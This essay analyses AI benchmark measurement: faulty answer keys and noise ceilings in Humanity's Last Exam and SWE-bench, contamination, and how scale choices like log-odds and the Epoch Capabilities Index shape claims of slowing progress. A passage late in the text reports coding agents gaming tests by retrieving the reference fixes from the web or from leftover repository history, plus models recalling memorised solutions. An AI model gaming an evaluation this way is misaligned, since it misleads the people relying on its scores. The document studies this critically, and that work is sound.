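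Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the old version with Fable 5's 87% on the new one would show a 37-point gain, but some of that gain comes from the corrections. A fair comparison would test both models on the same version.

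Fable 5's score also limits how many errors can remain. The answers are large numbers or complex objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being correct. An honest solver would hardly ever match a wrong key by luck. At most about 13% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 can therefore still have keys that reject right answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Selecting questions that models get wrong can also select questions with wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, whose developers rejected any submission that leading models answered correctly. If a question's key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question stays in.

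Suppose people submit 10,000 questions, 5% have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter leaves 1,900 sound questions and nearly all of the 500 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers then have to find the faulty questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

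FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. A perfect solver would therefore score about 70% on this part of the exam if it got credit for every question that depended on interpretation, and about 50% if it got credit for none. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, later ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%. Neither estimate necessarily applies to the rest of the exam, which emphasizes mathematics.

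In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, a Chinese company that also develops models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Nearly three-quarters were therefore revised or marked uncertain, but not necessarily because their answer keys were wrong. The team also checked the worked solutions that come with the answers and counted unnecessary steps as defects, although these don't affect a model's score.

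The scores are more informative about the answer keys. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original statement or answer was wrong. If both figures cover the same set of questions and the whole gain came from the faulty ones, 18% to 33% of them were faulty.

Models gained only 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions because they couldn't solve most of them even with a correct key. Better models would have gained more, so the same faults lower scores by more points as models improve. If e is 25% and faulty questions earn no points, a model that can solve 20% of the material scores 15%, a loss of 5 points, and a model that can solve 80% scores 60%, a loss of 20 points.

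### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

Land and Bikel look for wrong answer keys by using answers that models have already given. On a sound question, stronger models are more likely to match the key. When the key is wrong, this pattern tends to reverse, because strong models agree on the right answer and are marked wrong, while weak models sometimes match the key by luck or by making the same mistake.

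They collected answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability, then fitted two curves to each question to show how the chance of matching the answer key changes with ability. The first curve has to approach 100% for the strongest models, and the second has to approach zero. They treated a question as suspect if the second curve fit better, and ranked the suspect questions by how much better it fit.

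Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 98% of the top 100 suspects had wrong answer keys, as did 95% of the top 200. The list is less reliable further down. Of all 874 suspects, 81% had a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions.

That 3% matters because it applies to about 18,300 questions. The weighted formula gives about 710 faulty questions among the suspects and 550 among the rest, for an overall rate of 6.6%. More than 40% of the faulty questions were therefore not on the list of suspects. A benchmark's maintainers can use the list to decide where to start repairs, but estimating the ceiling still requires a sample of the other questions.

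A simpler method works almost as well. Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key gives a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. The curve-fitting method also needs a fairly large group of models. Land and Bikel found that its precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models but fell to 71% with seven.

The precision figures depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the group left the ranking almost unchanged, but that does not rule out mistakes that all strong models share.

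On GPQA Diamond the method flagged six questions. Land and Bikel assume that the benchmark's expert-written keys are right, so they count these as false alarms, in which weak models guessed and strong ones chose the same tempting wrong option. The models' answers alone are not enough to tell this apart from a wrong key. The method also cannot work when every model gives the same answer, so Land and Bikel had to inspect by hand the 27 questions that all the generative models failed. On a benchmark that models have nearly solved, such questions may be most of the ones they still get wrong.

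### When a correction misleads

Epoch AI, FutureHouse and Zhai's team also used models in their audits. Models can find errors that tired reviewers miss, but reviewers who defer to them will bring the answer key closer to the models' answers. The models would then look nearly perfect on the corrected test whether or not they were. To guard against this, experts can answer a random sample of questions before they see the key or any model's answer. Evaluators can also score models that had no part in the audit.

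Corrections can also change a test's difficulty. Adding a missing assumption may hint at the method, and removing disputed questions may remove the ones that are hardest for models. If a model gets 90% of 460 clear questions and 50% of 40 disputed ones, it scores 86.8% overall. Dropping the disputed questions raises its score to 90%, even though the answer key for the remaining questions is the same. Comparing models therefore requires scoring last year's best model on the cleaned test too. If this year's lead over it grows after the cleaning, the faults may have been hiding progress. If the lead is still negligible and both models are well below the new ceiling, the case for a plateau is stronger.

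Where experts can't agree, calculating the ceiling twice is safer, once counting the disputed questions as sound and once as faulty. The 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam are 28% of the total. Even if every other question is now sound, the ceiling of a version that keeps the uncertain questions could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. Scores that level off at 50% would be well below that range, but 75% might already be as high as an error-free solver could get.

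## Worked case: the stall on SWE-bench Verified near 80 per cent

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) noted that the best score on this test of software repair had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. The answer depends on the benchmark's noise ceiling, and published estimates of the share of faulty tasks differ by a factor of three.

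### How the benchmark grades a code change

Each task is based on a reported problem that developers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. It is not shown the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the problem is gone. Others pass before and after the fix, so they check whether the model's edit broke other parts of the program. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

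The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not every possible correct one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the original SWE-bench, where a test required a warning message to match the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to drop it. The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 539. To get to 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a person more than an hour and chose the rest at random. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard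 ones.

Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the benchmark's tasks in under an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half of the reported problems date from 2020 or earlier. The fixes had been public for years before the newest models were trained, and OpenAI warned of contamination when it released the benchmark.

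### OpenAI's audit and the ceiling it implies

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool in the Python project pylint read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error.

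In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, a task from the mathematics library sympy describes one missing root in a function for modular arithmetic, but the original fix dealt with three problems in that function, and the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

If none of the 82 tasks can earn a point, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the best score of 80.9%. If the leading models earned all their points on sound tasks, their failure rate on those tasks fell from 10.4% to 3.2% during the six months of the stall, a drop of more than two-thirds.

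Auditing only the failures usually gives a poor estimate of the ceiling, but the problem is smaller here because o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks. Their tests therefore accept at least one solution that a model can produce. Some of those solutions may have come from memory, in which case the ceiling is lower still for a model that has not memorised them.

The assumption that models fail every faulty task is less safe. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, a model that solves them and scores 80.9% overall passes about 374 of the 418 sound tasks and fails the other 44 through its own mistakes. The ceiling would then explain only part of the stall, because better models could still have raised their scores by solving those 44.

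### Why other estimates are so much lower

Brand and Denain had put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10%. They looked at the five best submissions on the public leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none had solved. They read 40 of these and judged 14 faulty, or 35%. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%.

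The upper figure amounts to 50 faulty tasks, which at a rate of 35% would come from a pool of about 143. OpenAI's pool of 138 was almost the same size, so the disagreement is mainly about what share of the difficult tasks is faulty.

Part of the gap may come from how the two reviews selected difficult tasks. A model can pass an overly narrow test by happening to pick the right name. If this happens 30% of the time, all five submissions would fail the task only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so most such tasks would not have been among the 85 that Brand and Denain sampled from. But o3 would almost certainly fail at least once in 64 runs, which would put the task in OpenAI's audit.

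This can't explain the whole gap, though. Suppose that OpenAI's 138 tasks included all 85 of the unsolved ones, and that 35% of those (about 30) were faulty. To reach 82 faulty tasks, 52 of the other 53 would have to be faulty too, which is hard to believe. The two groups of reviewers probably also used different standards for calling a task faulty. It isn't clear why OpenAI's standard was so much stricter, since Brand and Denain say that they were deliberately strict themselves.

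METR's figure is lower still. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study of whether project maintainers would accept models' code, METR also showed maintainers 31 patches that the tests had rejected. These covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task (3.7%). With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%. The tasks came from three projects, not including Django.

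Another difference is that OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted cases in which the tests had rejected one. If half of the 27 tasks were faulty but models had written a correct patch for only one in ten of those, METR would have found about one wrongly rejected patch. METR's result therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's, but it suggests that when the models in METR's study failed, their code was usually wrong.

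### Signs that models had seen the solutions

One of the tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved requires a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a remark that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. That information comes from the project's later history, and a solver needs it to pass the badly specified test.

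OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2's chat version reproduced the original fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task description and the fix when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the strongest cases. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected or how many points they added. Its statement that higher scores "increasingly reflect" exposure during training goes further than this evidence.

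Attempts to measure the effect have had mixed results. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that when Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file that needed fixing, the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on outside tasks. But the outside tasks may have been harder or less clearly written. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), Yang, Qin and colleagues therefore paired benchmark tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects and roughly the same time. On 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 had the right file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for that 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23, so the gap could be due to chance. The comparison fixes were public too, and if the model had also seen those in training, the gap would understate its familiarity with the benchmark.

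*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding the tasks it classified as contaminated lowered the scores of the ten best leaderboard submissions by up to a relative 11.8%, which would be about nine points for a model at 80%. The drop was more than 20% on tasks rated as taking one to four hours, but the benchmark has only about 42 of those, so a few tasks could account for it.

### A score ten points above the ceiling

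Six weeks after OpenAI published its audit, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9%, averaged over five trials. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6%. In the forum thread *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, one commenter who converts these scores into time horizons had been unsure whether 93.9% was possible. The 50% horizon rose from 6 hours to 34 under this conversion. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the result "could really be anything".

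How surprising the score is depends on whose count of faulty tasks is right:

| Share of tasks that are faulty | Ceiling if faulty tasks earn nothing | Faulty tasks that a model scoring 93.9% must have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Brand and Denain, low) | 95.0% | possibly none |
| 10% (Brand and Denain, high) | 90.0% | at least 20 of 50 |
| 16.4% (OpenAI) | 83.6% | at least 52 of 82 |

Even if Mythos Preview made no mistakes on the sound tasks, it must have passed nearly two-thirds of the tasks that OpenAI counted as faulty. Some of those passes could reflect skill. A thorough programmer who is asked to fix one fault in the sympy function might notice the other two and fix them too. But only 26 of the 82 faulty tasks had tests that were too wide, and seven had other faults. Even if the model passed all 33, it must also have passed about 19 tasks with tests that were too narrow. To pass those,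 it had to match a detail the description didn't give, by inferring it from the surrounding code, by luck or from memory.

Anthropic argues that memorization does not explain the improvement. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the patch was memorized, then excluded the suspicious tasks from every model's score. At its reference setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks on each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was originally 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 points remained. Anthropic also reports gains on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data.

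This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence against partial memorization, as in the `edit_only` case, where a model remembers one name and writes the rest itself, because the finished patch may look nothing like the original. Anthropic concedes that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks.

Mythos Preview passed about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 passed 31 faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, between 21 and 51 of the additional passes were on faulty tasks. The gain on sound tasks would then be between about 15 and 45, which is real progress but of very uncertain size. Scoring both models on the 418 tasks without known faults would remove much of that uncertainty.

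The stall wasn't evidence that models had reached a limit, whichever count is right. If OpenAI's is right, the leading models were close to the highest score an honest solver could expect, so a flat line was likely whether or not they were improving. If Brand and Denain's is right, the leaders had 9 to 14 points left to gain, and the next model gained 13 within weeks. The rise that followed wasn't clean evidence of progress either, because OpenAI's count implies that many of the new points came from tasks that don't measure skill fairly.

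### The replacement had the same problems

In February OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks with longer code changes. OpenAI's contamination test had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the rise began before OpenAI recommended the benchmark.

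OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and confirmed 200 as faulty (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions call for a single space where the hidden test requires two.

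Some of the faulty tests accept incomplete solutions, which doesn't lower a good solver's score, so subtracting the full shares from 100% would give too low a ceiling, 66% to 73%. The agents put such tests at 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers at 9.4%. Excluding them from the faulty shares gives closer estimates of the ceiling, about 77% from the agents' figures and 75% from the engineers'. The best score was again above the ceiling, by 4 or 5 points. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a successor and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

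Models could also look the answers up. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an experiment at Cursor, a company that sells a code editor and trains its own coding models, called Composer. An AI auditor read the record of every attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and judged that 63% of the successful ones on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix. Usually the model had found it on the public web, and sometimes in the project's own change history, which the test environment had left in place. Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again:

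| Model | Benchmark | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor produced these results itself and uses the post to argue for private benchmarks like the one it runs. But its own model's score fell the most, which makes the figures more believable.

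Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87.1 points on SWE-bench Pro (63%), but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. The model could therefore solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix without looking anything up. Sealing had a larger effect on the measured progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment and by 6.0 points in the sealed one. About 60% of the apparent progress between the two models came from Opus 4.8's greater use of look-ups.

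NIST, the US standards agency, notes that agents tested on SWE-bench Verified searched the code's change history and found later versions of the code. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed the later history from the test environment.

In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) introduced a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, with 391 tasks fixed and 89 discarded. Together these make up 66% of the original tasks, but the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30% because 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, often to stop unrelated tests from running. Whenever a repair changed a task's instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the new version from the text alone.

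With the internet blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Dan and colleagues had used that model's failures to find faults, which may have favoured it slightly, but Kimi K3, which was not used in the audit, reached 97.5%. Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model memorised in training, so even these scores may be somewhat too high. V2 can still distinguish weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 87.2%. But Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so the best score on V2 will stay almost flat however fast models improve.

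## Choosing the scale on which progress is plotted

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by less than two percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but Kimi K3 failed about four times as many tasks. When scores like these are plotted over time, whether progress seems to slow can depend on whether the plot shows differences in percentage points or ratios of failure rates.

### One series on three scales

Suppose that the best score on a test is 80% in the first year, then 90%, 95% and 97.5%.

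| Year | Correct | Gain in points | Wrong | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | – | 20% | 1.39 | – |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 3.66 | 0.72 |

The error rate halves every year, so progress is steady in relative terms. But each year's gain in percentage points is half the previous year's, and progress slows slightly when measured in log-odds.

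Someone who wants to know how many more tasks out of 100 a model will complete needs percentage points. Someone who has to find and repair the model's mistakes cares more about the error rate, because halving it halves the repairs. Log-odds are useful for comparing progress on hard and easy tests, because they treat both ends of the range alike. A rise in accuracy from 2.5% to 5% adds 0.72 to the log-odds, as does a rise from 95% to 97.5%. On the error-rate scale, the first rise would hardly be visible, since errors fall only from 97.5% to 95%.

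Log-odds also magnify chance differences between scores near 0% or 100%. For a test of n questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the score as a proportion. With 200 questions, that is 0.18 at a score of 80% and 0.45 at 97.5%. The final gain of 0.72 comes from only five more correct answers. Its standard error is about 0.56 if the two scores are independent, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

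### Correcting for guessing and for the ceiling

Log-odds assume that scores can range from 0% to 100%, so analysts have to rescale raw scores first, as Epoch AI does for its index. With g as the score from guessing and c as the noise ceiling, the rescaled score is

p′ = (p − g) / (c − g)

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this correction for WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models get five attempts to submit working code. Scores below the guessing level count as zero.

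After the correction, the odds of success are (p − g) / (c − p). The denominator is the distance to the ceiling, so a small error in c has a large effect when a score is close to the ceiling. The table shows the first three scores from the example under three possible ceilings, with g at zero.

| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds gain from 80% to 90% | Log-odds gain from 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
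| 98% | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 96% | 1.10 | 1.85 |

The same scores show a slight slowdown, a slight speed-up or a strong acceleration, depending on the assumed ceiling. Analysts who assume 100% when the true ceiling is 96% will report a slowdown that didn't happen, and the opposite mistake could make them miss a real one.

Audits rarely determine the ceiling to within four points, so a change of pace is weak evidence if it appears only with the lowest or only with the highest plausible ceiling. The log-odds are undefined for any score above the assumed ceiling, such as Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified if the ceiling is the 83.6% that OpenAI's audit implies.

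### From single questions to one index

The ECI gets around the limited range of any single benchmark with item response theory. In the theory's two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the slope, which determines how sharply success rises with ability. The log-odds of success are a(θ − b). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time.

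The same formula can link tests that different models took, as long as at least one model took both. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. The hard test is therefore two units more difficult. Model B took only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that test and three above the easy one. The formula predicts that B would score 95% on the easy test.

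Epoch AI applied this model to individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks. For the ECI, Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks in place of questions because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their equation is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a penalty for extreme values. The current index also uses Bayesian modelling, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so that its estimates include their uncertainty.

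The scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

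The public index instead anchors its scale to two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* includes a reply specifying that the upper anchor is GPT-5 at medium reasoning. Percentages of ECI values are therefore meaningless, so GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not make it 15% more capable.

### Why equal steps on the index may not be equal gains

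According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point jump on the ECI should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When the ECI launched, for example, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held throughout, a 20-point rise would mean a horizon 16 times as long, and steady growth on the index would mean exponential growth in the horizon.

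The spacing of the ECI depends on the assumed shape of the curve. With the S-shaped curve in the equation, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes as large a gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the second gain only about two-thirds as large as the first. The two versions fitted the data almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, so the scores can't be used to tell which spacing is right.

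A given gain in capability also affects some benchmarks more than others. In the original fit, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was 0.84 units above the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That difference multiplies the odds of success by 2.3 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by 29 on one with a slope of 4.

The choice of benchmarks affects the scale too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though no model's answers had changed. They also suspect that the fit overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Later results could therefore change estimates already on the chart.

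Some models are also uneven in ways one number can't capture. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. On a single axis, adding many coding benchmarks could raise the scores of models that are good at coding even if the models hadn't changed.

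These choices may affect the gaps between individual models more than the overall rise. Ho and colleagues refitted their model to 100 random selections of benchmarks, and in 95% of these fits the frontier rose by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But refitting in this way can't correct a bias shared by the whole collection of benchmarks they drew from.

### From step accuracy to task length

The relation between scores and task length can be derived directly if a few assumptions hold. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, that the steps are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 50% and solving for n gives

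n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.5% it completes a 138-step task half the time, and at 99.9% a 693-step task. Step accuracy rises by 0.5 percentage points and then by 0.4, while task length doubles and then grows fivefold. When step accuracy is close to 100%, task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

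*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short-task benchmarks can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. The paper also tests how models handle long tasks that need no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, without reasoning before it answered.

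Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the test were almost perfect on the first turn. The larger ones kept the running total correct for many more turns, an advantage that a one-turn test would not have shown. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

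The shortfall arose because accuracy fell during the runs, so the steps weren't independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that turn after an error-free history, but less accurate after a faulty one. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

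Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three tests of AI agents, and judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect. They caution that judging which steps in such runs were correct is partly subjective.

Independence also fails when a model notices and repairs its mistakes, which can let it last longer than the formula predicts. And in real tasks, some steps are much harder than others. On about two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, METR got the same result in all six runs. If each run had had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have matched on only about 3% of those tasks. GPT-5's success therefore depended mostly on the task, probably on whether it contained something the model couldn't do.

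In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues named many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula, with 0.8 in place of 0.5, converts these lengths to step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. The lengths are uncertain because each model had only 20 to 50 runs. But if the accuracies are about right, a test of single steps would need well over 10,000 questions to reliably distinguish GPT-5 from Claude Sonnet 4.

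A flat line can hide progress in this way only if the remaining errors are still becoming rarer. A model whose step accuracy stays at 99% will also stay at 69 steps.

### All-or-nothing and partial scoring

Many benchmarks give a point only for a fully completed task. Suppose every task has ten independent steps and the log-odds of getting each step right rise by 1 each year.

| Year | Steps correct | Tasks fully correct | Gain in log-odds of completing a task |
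|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | – |
| 2 | 73% | 4.4% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 88% | 28.1% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 95% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 98% | 83.4% | 1.1 |

The share of completed tasks rises by 4 points at first, then by 24, 33 and 22. The chart seems to show a stall, a sudden breakthrough and the start of a slowdown, even though the models improved at a constant rate on each step. Converting the share to log-odds removes the apparent stall but makes the whole series look like a slowdown.

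In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this effect in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores jumped at larger model sizes when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly with size when the researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one.

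Later work found that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported that on some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. Scoring still matters for plateau claims, because a flat line near zero on an all-or-nothing benchmark may hide steady improvement.

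Partial credit can also mislead, because scores can rise as models complete more of the easy steps while still failing the hard one. A model that completes nine of the ten steps needed to book a flight has not booked it. The ECI includes benchmarks of both kinds, such as The Agent Company, which reports the share of tasks resolved, and the game benchmark Balrog, which reports average progress.

If partial scores rise while full completions stay flat, the models are getting further before they fail. This is evidence that their ability is still growing, though a customer who needs finished work may not benefit yet. If both are flat and well below their maximums, the scoring rule is a much less likely explanation for the plateau.

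### What remains if scores can only rank models

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a vertical axis suitable for claims that progress has slowed. Such claims compare the size of this year's gain with last year's, which requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. A benchmark may show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Stretching or compressing parts of its scale keeps the ranking the same but can turn a steady rise into a plateau, or a plateau into a steady rise.

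Time horizons have the same problem, even though hours have a true zero. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis notes that if ability grew in proportion to minutes, this one update would be a greater advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, but using a logarithmic scale to avoid it is also a choice.

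The objection is right about "ability" in general, and it weakens the view in Epoch AI's *FAQ* that a change in the ECI's slope shows faster or slower progress. Lewis suspects that part of the ECI's 2024 speed-up came from newer benchmarks that separate reasoning models more sharply. Plotting only the models' ranks wouldn't solve the problem. The chart would look similar, because ranks and ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97, but a company could make its line climb faster by splitting one large upgrade into ten small releases.

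Claims that progress has stopped depend less on the choice of scale. If no new model beats last year's best on a sound test with plenty of room for higher scores, the plot of the best score so far is flat on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. Comparisons over the same range of scores also hold on all of these scales. Suppose closed models took 10 months to go from 50% to 70% on a benchmark, and open-weight models later took 15 months. The open-weight models took longer to make the same advance, however large it looks on a given scale.

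The objection is also weak when a claim is about something people can count. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises checking a benchmark's units before using its scores, and suggests tracking concrete milestones instead of combining them into one number. A company that uses AI to process invoices can say that errors per 1,000 invoices halved every six months until June and have barely fallen since. This claim doesn't depend on whether half as many errors means twice the ability.

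Large slowdowns are also hard to explain by the choice of scale alone. Suppose a score rose from 80% to 90% in one year and to 90.5% in the next. The gain falls from 10 points to 0.5, or from 0.81 to 0.06 in log-odds. The two gains would be equal in log-odds only if the ceiling were about 90.52%, just above the latest score. If an audit has ruled out such a low ceiling, anyone who still attributes the slowdown to the scale needs a specific reason why the last half-point was so hard to gain.

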